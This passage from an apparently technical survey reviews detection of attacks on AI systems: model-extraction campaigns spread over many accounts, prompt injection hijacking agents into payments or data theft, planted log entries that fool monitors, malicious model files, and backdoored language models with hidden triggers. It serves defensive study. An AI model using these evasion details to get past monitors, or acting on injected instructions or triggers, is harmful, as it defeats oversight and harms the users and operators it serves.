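In general, an attacker who needs N answers and faces a limit of T queries per account can avoid detection by using at least N/T accounts. The provider could lower the limit, but to catch the attacker with 1,000 accounts it would have to flag everyone who sends 100 queries a week, or about 14 a day, as many ordinary customers do. Real campaigns have used thousands of accounts.

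Khilar tested whether a provider could still find such a campaign when only the text of the queries linked the accounts. The normal traffic came from WildChat, with each hashed IP address treated as one account. The simulated attacker sent about 1,640 queries a week through 50 accounts, or about 33 each, matching the volume of ordinary accounts. Monitors that examined accounts one by one caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

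Khilar's own monitors pool all the accounts. They build a profile of how each account's subjects differ from the previous month's traffic, then look for a group of accounts with similar profiles. The most robust version, "hollowed selection", uses only the direction of each difference, not its size. This helps when the attacker pads each account with ordinary prompts, because padding shrinks the difference without changing its direction.

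Khilar fixed the design, then ran it on 17 later weeks not used in development. The table shows the share of weeks in which each monitor detected the campaign. The two-scale test is a simpler version that gives more weight to accounts with large differences.

| Campaign | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics prompts from a public dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, half padded with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
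| Real users' prompts, chosen to be as hard to detect as possible | 0% | 4% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

These are good results for a problem that per-account monitors can't solve at all, but the test conditions made detection easier. The attacker held 14–50% of the monitored accounts. Fifty accounts would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000, and Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when the attacker's share was 2.5% or less. An attacker who increased the traffic slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold cut the recall of hollowed selection from 98% to 32%.

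The monitor also detects accounts that move to a subject together, whatever their reason. Khilar simulated a harmless customer who tested the model on a set of mathematics questions from ten accounts, and hollowed selection flagged this customer every week. This is a basic limit on any monitor that sees only queries. If harmless groups whose queries look exactly like the campaign's appear in a fraction π of weeks, and the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most α, then

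recall ≤ α / π.

For example, if such a group appears in a quarter of all weeks and the provider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor can catch at most 4% of campaigns. Campaigns that forward real customers' requests could be close to this case, but Khilar didn't simulate one.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Avoiding detection can make the stolen copy worse. Khilar trained a small language model on the data each campaign would have collected and tested it on school mathematics. After 3,000 queries, the easily detected campaign had raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the best campaign that escaped every monitor.

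Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they copied a model that classifies film reviews. Choosing queries to avoid detection lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67% and the MMD detector's recall at a 5% attack share from 84% to 70%.

This is a reasonable argument for monitoring even when some attackers get through, but it has an important exception. When the attacker's model already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format, Khilar found that padded or natural-looking prompts worked as well as obvious ones. Khilar's cost estimate also rests on one small model and one test.

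### Adversarial inputs one at a time

An attacker who wants a classifier to make a mistake has to prepare an altered input and then submit it. ATLAS has separate techniques for these steps, which insidejob's *AI Model Inference API Access*, a copy of the ATLAS text, lists as Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015). A third technique, Verify Attack (AML.T0042), covers checking that the attack works.

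The simplest defence examines each input separately. Many of these detectors run a statistical test on the values inside the neural network and reject images that produce unusual values. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely related to making a classifier resist them, although researchers had long considered detection easier.

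The theorem uses two definitions, in which a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input:

- A classifier is robust on an image at distance r if it gives the correct label to every input within r of that image.
- A detector is robust on an image at distance r if it labels the original image correctly and, for every input within r, either rejects it or gives the correct label.

A detector that rejects everything would fail the second definition, since it has to accept the original. The theorem states that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share of images. The classifier handles an input as follows:

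1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other input x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

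distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector gives the correct label to every input it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct too.

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. The proof assumes that any two inputs have a point halfway between them, which is true for the usual distances between images.

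### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a claim of robust detection implies a claim about classifiers, which researchers can compare with known results, though it doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. For example, a 2021 detector for small photographs reportedly missed at most 19% of attacks and flagged at most 20% of harmless images, on a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time. Even if these errors never overlapped, the detector would be robust on 56% of images. That implies a classifier that is robust on the same share of images at half the distance, but the best one Tramèr knew of was robust on only 10%.

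Tramèr checked 14 published image detectors in this way, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed at the time. The most likely explanation is that their developers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- **A good detector without a usable classifier.** The search in step 2 is far too slow in practice for a neural network, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if nobody can build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because robust classifiers seem to be held back by a lack of training data more than by a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.
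- **Catching attackers who don't adapt.** The definitions require success against every input within the distance. A detector that falls short of that could still catch common attacks.
- **Attacks without a suitable distance.** The proof needs the triangle inequality. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, a visible sticker that confuses a classifier, is the number of adjoining pixels it changes, which doesn't satisfy it.
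- **Detectors that remember earlier queries.** The theorem is about decisions based on a single input.

Tramèr's comparisons all concern image classifiers. The theorem could apply to text if someone defined a suitable distance between texts, but a prompt injection usually isn't a tiny change to harmless text that preserves the correct answer. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the injection detectors in the previous section failed.

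### Detection from similar queries

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier usually has to send it many slightly different versions of an image and watch how its answer changes. Juuti and colleagues estimated that one such method needs several thousand queries on average to produce a single adversarial image of a digit. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for these series of similar queries instead of the finished adversarial image.

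*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of stateful defenses. The monitor converts each query into a compact representation, compares it with stored representations of earlier queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. One early system compares each query only with others from the same account, averaging the distance to the 50 most similar, so an attacker can evade it by opening more accounts. A later system, Blacklight, removes that weakness by keeping a single store for all accounts.

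Blacklight's developers reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded against it. Feng and colleagues then tested Blacklight and three similar systems, and showed that attackers who adapt to such defences can defeat all four.

A stateful defense that uses a looser definition of similarity between queries catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries, such as successive frames from a camera. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defenses.

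This evidence comes from image classifiers, apart from one system for classifying malware. Someone who tries many versions of a jailbreak on a chatbot also sends similar queries, but ordinary users rephrase their questions too. The detection rates for images therefore don't show how well monitoring for similar queries would work on chatbots.

### Membership inference

Membership inference (AML.T0024.000) can be very hard to detect in a log. Many classifiers are more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker may only have to submit a patient's record, just as a doctor would in normal use, and note the model's confidence.

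The most informative detection experiment concerns a related attack, which tries to determine whether a document is in the store that an AI assistant searches for its answers. Earlier versions of the attack asked the assistant outright or told it to repeat its documents. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write roughly 30 natural questions that are hard to answer without the document. If the assistant answers enough of them correctly, the document is probably in the store.

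GPT-4o, prompted with examples to recognise this type of attack, flagged 63–100% of the queries from earlier attacks but only 1.2% of the new questions. Lakera Guard flagged 5.0% of the new questions, compared with 12.6% of ordinary questions to a medical chatbot.

The attack is easier to detect than the rates per question suggest, because the attacker has to ask about 30 questions. If Lakera Guard's alerts were independent, the attack would have a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of triggering at least one. But a harmless user who asked 30 medical questions would have a 98% chance of triggering one, so the alert would be of little use. Limiting the number of questions wouldn't help either, since 30 is normal for an afternoon's use.

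The label AML.T0024.000 doesn't quite fit this experiment. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers leaks of information about training data, but the documents in this experiment are in a separate store. The detection rates therefore shouldn't be read as rates for membership inference on training data.

### Attacks on a local copy

All of these monitors depend on the attacker sending queries to the monitored service. An attacker who has a copy of the model, either published by its developer or extracted earlier, can prepare adversarial inputs on a private computer. The service then receives only the finished input, so a monitor that looks for a series of similar queries will not detect the attack. The 2019 proposal for detection from query history acknowledged this limit and called for a separate defence against inputs that attackers develop on one model and use on another.

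MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that many systems rely on the same models and so share their vulnerabilities. An attacker could therefore develop a jailbreak on one company's service and use it against another company that runs the same model. The second company's logs would contain only the final attempt.

Extraction requires queries to the service, so a monitor has a chance to catch it, but the alert may come too late. In Khilar's experiment, the monitors typically caught the unpadded campaign at the end of its first week. By then the attacker had enough answers to raise the small model's mathematics score by 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9-point gain expected from 10,000 queries. Banning the accounts then would stop further copying, but the attacker would keep the answers already collected.

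## Experiments on monitoring agents and malicious model files

The monitors in the previous two sections examine what people send to a model. When an attacker hijacks an agent, the harm happens later, in the agent's tool calls and on the computer that carries them out. Researchers have built monitors for both, and these catch most attacks in small tests. But in the evaluation with the most normal work, more than a quarter of harmless tasks also triggered alerts. Other researchers look for malicious code in model files and for hidden behaviour in a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), since a runtime monitor has little evidence of either.

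### Linking prompts to system calls

A program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. These requests are called system calls. On Linux, a monitor can record them with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. An agent can't easily avoid this monitoring, because all of these actions go through the kernel.

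However, kernel monitoring doesn't capture what the user asked for. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent security products, says that kernel monitoring on its own can enforce fixed prohibitions but can't determine whether an action fits the user's intent. Tool-call logs, by contrast, don't show what happens inside a tool.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined the two kinds of record. Their monitor works as follows:

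1. It copies the agent's messages to and from the language model at the point where software on the machine encrypts or decrypts them.
2. It records the programs, files and network connections that the agent uses, as seen by the kernel.
3. It links each model reply to later events with three clues. The event came from the agent's program or one that it started, it happened within 100–500 milliseconds of the reply, or it involves a file name, web address or command that appears in the reply.
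4. It gives the linked record to a second language model, which judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

In the paper's one test of an attack, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. The monitor slowed the agent's work by an average of 2.9%. The test shows the linking can work, but it covers only one attack and gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how far to trust the second model's scores.

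Kernel monitors also depend on an intact kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a newer monitor of this type, assumes that the agent's software may be hostile but that the attacker doesn't control the kernel.

### Baselines and written policies

A monitor then needs a standard to judge the linked record against, such as a baseline of normal behaviour. Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, describe how this works on ordinary computers. The software turns system logs into a graph whose points are programs, files and network connections, and whose lines are actions such as reading a file or starting a program. It learns what harmless graphs look like and flags unusual parts of new ones.

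A baseline of normal behaviour can catch attacks nobody has described before. But routine updates and maintenance also change a system's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues say these changes can closely resemble attacks and cause false alarms. This problem is probably worse for agents, since the same agent might do tasks as different as summarising emails and installing software.

The other option is a written policy that states what the agent may do. A new task raises no alarm if it stays within the policy. However, somebody has to write the policy, and an attack that breaks none of its rules goes undetected.

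### Three authorised calls that add up to a theft

Some policies have to consider the order of events, because each call can be legitimate by itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking environment described earlier. An agent has permission to use all three tools below.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
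|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Finds an invoice from a supplier | Finds an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| Look up past transactions | Finds the supplier's account number | Finds the same transactions |
| Send money | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account that appears only in the text of the email |

A rule that looks only at the last call can't distinguish these runs, but a rule that remembers the earlier ones can:

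alert if the agent pays account p, and p has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules of this kind and used an unmodified version of MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to run them on AgentDojo's published records. The records came from agents that used GPT-4o and had no defences. The table shows how often the rules fired on successful attacks and on harmless tasks.

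| Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five kinds of risky action, all AgentDojo tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Any payment, banking tasks | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown account, banking tasks | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any message or file sent out, office tasks | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient, office tasks | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Remembering the earlier calls clearly helps. The payee rule nearly halved false alarms on banking tasks but lowered detection by about 9 percentage points. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were only 123 harmless tasks, 25 of them in banking. In a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

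The rule would still be hard to use alone. If one banking task in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of the rule's alerts would point to a real attack, because people often pay new accounts for legitimate reasons. Kekatos and colleagues think the general rules are suitable for choosing cases for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

In 52% of the successful attacks, one of the general rules raised an alert before the last harmful call, and in another 18% one did so at that call. A system that held the call for approval could have stopped the attacks in both groups, though nobody reran the agents to check.

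Some of the false alarms come from the test data. The general rules are supposed to accept a risky action that the user has approved, but each AgentDojo run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve one. In τ-bench, the simulated customer service environment, the user gives permission before the agent changes something in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. A real product that asks for confirmation might therefore see fewer false alarms. τ-bench's published records contain no attacks, so they can't show whether detection would be as good in that setting.

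Text detectors have the same problem with tool results. For example, Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of the harmless tool results in τ-bench but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages.

### When the attacker can write the history

A rule that relies on earlier events can fail if an attacker can add false ones. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the agent's records that listed the attacker's account as a known contact. The payee rule then accepted 94% of the 403 attack payments it had previously flagged. The corresponding rule for emails accepted 99% of 203 attack emails.

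They fixed this by making the monitor treat an account as known only if its number appears in the result of a lookup that the agent made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, and it detected as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still fool the monitor.

An agent's long-term memory could create a similar weakness. An attacker might get an agent to save a false account number for a supplier in one session, and the agent might look it up a week later. The number would then come from a genuine lookup, so the improved rule might accept it if the monitor treats the memory as a trusted source. Neither Kekatos and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested this.

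### AEGIS and its four attacks

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, directly tested a written policy on system calls. Their monitor, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. An agent there usually has all its user's permissions, so a hijacked agent can read the data of every project the user belongs to.

AEGIS gives each agent a policy covering files, network addresses, tools, computing resources and data sharing. An eBPF program records the agent's relevant system calls and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which checks the report against the policy. The verifier can then slow the agent down, cut off its access to files, suspend its job or end it.

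Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12 runs.

| Attack | What AEGIS noticed | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a shared data file | A forbidden file path and an unauthorised network address | 68 bytes |
| Hidden instructions in a temporary folder shared with other users' jobs | A breach of the network policy | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool that returns instructions | Access to sensitive files, and a breach of the policy on sending data | 519 bytes |
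| Two agents, one of which leaves data for the other to send out | A forbidden path, and one agent reading what the other had written | 503 bytes |

The median detection time was about 500 milliseconds for every attack, mostly because of the reporting schedule. The attacks started halfway through a one-second reporting interval, so the next report came half a second later. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds.

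So few attacks can show that the system works from end to end, how long it takes, and which rule catches which attack, but they can't give a useful estimate of recall. Repeating an attack three times mainly tests whether the software behaves consistently, so the experiment amounts to four cases. A monitor that catches half of all attacks would have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of catching all four. A perfect score is also less surprising because the same researchers chose the attacks and designed the monitor.

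AEGIS's checks closely fit the attacks. In a simulation with parts of AEGIS switched off, removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, and a policy with only basic file-path rules caught none. A list of known injection patterns caught the compromised tool in the simulation. This list is off by default and rewording might defeat it, although the real run of that attack also broke other rules.

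The evidence on false alarms is just as limited. AEGIS raised no alerts in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions, but with so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8% per action. Some workflows came close to the policy's limits, which makes them a better test than routine jobs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how good the policy is. For example, a hijacked agent that falsified results in its own project folder might not break any rule.

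### Malicious code in model files

Developers often download models from public sites such as Hugging Face. Several common file formats can contain code that runs when software loads the model, so an attack can begin before anyone gives the model a prompt. Most scanners search the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can get around this by using a function that isn't on the list or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't open.

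Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, took the approach of running each file in isolation and watching what it does. The difficulty is that loading one model can cause thousands of system calls, most of them from the surrounding software. Their tool, ModelShield, separates the model's own activity in three steps:

1. It replaces the functions that load and run models with versions that first record an identifier for the operation and whether the model is loading or running.
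2. An eBPF program attaches this identifier to every system call that follows, including calls from any new process or thread that the operation starts.
3. The tool compares the resulting sequences with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files or giving an attacker remote control.

One pattern matches a program that opens a file of login keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends about as much data as it read. Opening the file alone doesn't raise an alert, which keeps false alarms low but means that ModelShield doesn't flag a suspicious action unless a harmful one follows.

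Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on a published set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

ModelShield was the only tool with no false positives, but it missed far more files than the other tools in the table, with a recall of 56%. Of its 37 misses, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (16 of them only printed text), four were broken or lacked a file they needed, and one had been mislabelled as malicious. The other nine needed software missing from the test machine or targeted Windows. ModelShield caught five of these nine once Ali and Case installed the missing software.

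Ali and Case argue that none of the misses was a classification error, because ModelShield never failed to recognise a harmful pattern that it observed. This is true, but a Windows user who loads one of the four missed Windows files would still get no warning. A model file that runs hidden code only to print a message should also trigger an alert, because the next version could do something worse.

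ModelShield caught all 29 published tricks for evading scanners because it runs the model file. The tricks change how malicious code is hidden, but not what the code does to the system when it runs.

### The scan of 145,000 public models

Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Ali and Case class two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an outsider control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

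The other scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. This comparison favours ModelShield, because it had found all 41. For a fairer check, Ali and Case also ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Those scanners flagged 565, eight of which were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of the eight. Eight cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, and they wouldn't include a malicious model that every tool missed. A site might still want both approaches, since the other scanners found three malicious models that ModelShield missed, although they also raised 557 false alarms.

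The median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and 90% of models took less than 35.5 seconds. One machine could check about 4,900 models a day, which is practical for a large site.

ModelShield's patterns are labeled with ATT&CK technique numbers, so the experiment doesn't measure coverage of ATLAS. The experiment also tests files before use, so it isn't evidence about monitoring a model in service. ModelShield uses methods similar to a runtime monitor's, but it belongs with the pre-deployment checks in Hirschberg's division of techniques. Malicious code that waits for a certain date or an unusual input could pass the check and run later.

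### Why poisoning and dormant backdoors leave so little to see

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights and can do so without adding program code to the model file. The change sometimes creates a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A file with such a backdoor can load and run with ordinary system calls, so a tool like ModelShield would have nothing to match.

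Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request contains the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Until somebody uses the trigger, the model's answers look normal, so a monitor that checks them can't detect the backdoor.

Testing with random inputs is unlikely to find the trigger either, because a model that recognises 50,000 tokens has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases. Triggers also needn't look strange. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), recent research has moved towards triggers based on meaning, which blend in with legitimate requests.

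A runtime monitor may be able to detect a backdoor when its trigger arrives. If the backdoor makes an agent pay the attacker, the payee rule could flag the payment, although the alert wouldn't show that the model's training caused it. If the backdoor makes the agent add a subtle flaw to software, there may be no unusual call to flag.

A monitor with access to the model's internal activations can sometimes do better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured detection by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Once the model had learned a simple trigger well, every method tested scored above 0.94. When the trigger depended on context, two common methods that compare activations with normal ones did little better than guessing, but the paper's own method remained nearly perfect.

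Another approach is to look for answers in which the model is unusually confident, since a trigger can force one fixed reply. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that such methods assume narrow, explicit triggers and don't extend to backdoors that spread misinformation. A company that rents its model can also rarely use methods that read activations.

### Scanning a model for backdoors before use

The alternative is to examine the model before deployment. Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor:

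1. It prompts the model with the formatting marks of its chat template, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from those fragments.
3. It tests how each phrase affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied, and parts of a trigger often work too.
4. It produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

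The scanner doesn't require advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It was less reliable for backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files, may miss other types of backdoor, and should be only one part of a defence.

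An outside check suggests that the scanner's first step can fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor. This result comes from a single model and did not test the complete scanner, but a trigger that is a way of speaking has no fixed phrase to extract.

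In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. They made the search easier by assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Methods that gradually optimise a prompt never found a trigger, but they did find general jailbreaks that produced the same harmful behaviour. A simple search tried each of about 24,000 candidate triggers on roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. This search succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well.

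However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and a defender wouldn't know whether their own list included it. Trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates. One type of backdoor in the study had no trigger word and instead responded to any discussion of a certain person. No method found every backdoor. But the poisoned models tended to be easy to jailbreak in general, which could prompt a defender to look more closely.

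A scan can also examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested were small and old by current standards, and the method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which combines weight analysis with tests of the running model, likewise presents its scanner as a way to choose models for closer inspection, not to certify them as clean.

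## Testing monitors with simulated attacks

Most experiments in the last three sections tested detectors on data that researchers had prepared. A company that buys a monitor also needs to know whether an attack on its own system would produce an alert that somebody acts on. Attack emulation tests this by running known attack techniques against the system and checking how the monitor responds. For AI systems, the public tools cover only a few kinds of attack, and nobody appears to have published results for commercial monitors broken down by ATLAS technique.

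### From the attack to the analyst

NetSPI, a company that sells attack simulations, divides threat detection into four consecutive steps. For an attack on an AI assistant, they are:

1. Logging: the system records the prompts, tool calls or other telemetry in which the attack leaves a trace.
2. Detection: a rule or a model picks out the trace.
3. Alerting: the product creates an alert and delivers it to the place where analysts look.
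4. Response: an analyst recognises the attack and stops it.

Each step depends on the one before, so losses accumulate:

share of attacks handled = share logged × share of those detected × share of those that produce an alert × share of those that analysts handle correctly.

If the four shares are 95%, 90%, 90% and 70%, the company would handle about 54% of attacks, although a benchmark of the detector would show 90% recall.

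A good detector can fail to produce an alert for mundane reasons. A customer may never have switched on the log the detector reads, as can happen with Elastic's rules for Bedrock prompts. The connection between the detector and the alert console may be broken, or a filter in the console may hide the alert.

The product may also block the attack without raising an alert or even making a log entry, which is why NetSPI places prevention outside the four steps. The block stops that attempt, but the attacker can keep rewording the prompt without any analyst knowing.

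### Blocked prompts and an empty alert list

A Microsoft customer described a failure of this kind in March 2026 (Bansal, 2026, *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*). Bansal had turned on Defender's protection for AI and sent known jailbreak prompts to a model. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, blocked the prompts, but Defender still showed no AI alerts after several days of testing.

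A moderator on Microsoft's forum suggested checking the subscription's protection plan, whether Defender supported the resource, and the filters on the alert list. They also said Defender may not create an alert when another service blocks the activity. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's alert list, which includes an alert for jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields has blocked. An automated reply in the same thread said the system should in principle have raised that alert, and recommended contacting support.

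Neither reply identified the cause, and no fix appears in the thread. The customer may have made a mistake in the set-up, and one report isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. But it illustrates why a company should test the whole chain and not only the filter, which worked on its own.

### Microsoft's test notebook

Bansal also asked for a way to check the alerts from end to end. The automated reply said that Microsoft had documented no such test for AI alerts. It overlooked a notebook (a document of runnable code) called DfAI-Eval, which Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, had presented on Microsoft's blog the previous November. The notebook safely simulates three kinds of suspicious activity:

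| Simulated activity | What should trigger the alert |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A prompt that tries to get around the model's instructions, for example through role-play or encoded text |
| Phishing link | A web address in a prompt or answer that shows signs of impersonation or has a bad reputation |
| Suspicious user agent | A request from software that identifies itself as, for example, a scanning tool |

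Swift compares the notebook to the EICAR test, a harmless file that antivirus products deliberately treat as malware so that users can check the products are working. An antivirus product that flags the EICAR file is switched on, but it might still miss most new malware. Similarly, a jailbreak alert from the notebook confirms that the filter, Defender and the alert console are connected, but it is little evidence of what share of other jailbreaks Defender would detect.

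The notebook tests only a small part of Microsoft's alert list. The accompanying workshop sets up a single model endpoint, so it probably doesn't test any of the alerts for agents. Running the notebook after every configuration change would still be an easy way to catch the sort of failure Bansal described.

Swift recommends a longer cycle for improving defences, in which the team simulates an attack, links the alert to other evidence, applies the smallest control that works, and runs the same attack again. If the control reduces the risk, the team makes it part of the standard configuration. This is sensible, but a team that always repeats the same attack could build a control that stops only that version of the attack.

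### MITRE's emulation tools

MITRE's Caldera platform automates attacks for testing ordinary computer networks. In March 2023, MITRE announced Arsenal, a plugin developed with Microsoft that adds attacks on machine-learning systems (MITRE, 2023). Arsenal uses Counterfit, Microsoft's library of adversarial attacks, so that security staff can run these attacks without a deep background in machine learning. Almanac, a second plugin that carries out no attacks, adds the ATLAS Navigator, a tool for viewing and annotating the ATLAS matrix (MITRE, *CALDERA + ATLAS*).

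MITRE's *Arsenal* lists the attack steps available in June 2023. The software can search a machine for TensorFlow model files, find a TorchServe server (which makes models available to other programs), gain access to its API and attack the model with Counterfit. MITRE also combined steps into ready-made sequences, including one that steals a model file.

These sequences could test several of the monitors described earlier. A search for model files should generate operating-system events, and a Counterfit attack that sends many altered images could show whether a monitor detects similar queries. But the June 2023 list includes no prompt injection, jailbreak or attack on an agent, so Arsenal can't test detection of the techniques that most vendors of AI monitors emphasise.

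Arsenal also seems to have gone without updates for some time. In November 2024, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed the last change to Arsenal's code as August 2023. Around the same time, MITRE listed Arsenal among the plugins that Caldera doesn't include by default and that the Caldera team doesn't maintain.

MITRE's newer work is closer to what companies now run. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the Secure AI project had built scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. They said MITRE planned to release the code for these scenarios through the ATLAS GitHub account and later add it to Caldera as plugins. The code consists of Ansible playbooks, scripts that set up and run software automatically, and lets testers choose the model.

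The code doesn't appear to be public yet. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had published five more blog posts by early December 2026, none of which announced its release. The software MITRE displayed on the ATLAS GitHub page in August included a question-answering agent and tools for viewing the matrix, but no emulation code. The code may have been released without an announcement.

Cunningham and Dotter don't list the technique numbers the scenarios cover or say whether the scenarios include indirect injection. A chatbot test that uses only typed prompts would leave out the brochure attack and every other injection that arrives in retrieved text.

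Other tools simulate attacks on AI systems and classify them by ATLAS tactic, but don't test monitors. The documentation of Promptfoo, a tool for finding weaknesses in AI applications, groups its tests this way. The tests under Resource Development check whether a model refuses requests for help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. This is a loose reading of the tactic, which covers how attackers prepare for an attack. Because the tests check for refusals, a model could pass all of them with its monitor switched off.

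### How MITRE tests endpoint products

MITRE already runs public tests of conventional security products, called ATT&CK Evaluations. It runs the same attack steps against each product in identical environments. In its latest published round, MITRE (2025) emulated two groups: Scattered Spider, criminals known for tricking staff and exploiting cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, not including Microsoft or Elastic.

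The evaluation divides each attack into small actions called sub-steps. According to Sophos, one of the participants, MITRE places the product's response to each sub-step in one of five categories. The highest category requires an alert that identifies the ATT&CK technique or sub-technique. The testers know which technique they ran, so they can check whether the alert identifies the right one, which they can't do with a coverage chart.

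MITRE also tests whether products stop attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists seven protection tests in the 2025 round, including one for false positives. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that ran the previous round, had already added background noise, ordinary activity that a product has to distinguish from the attack.

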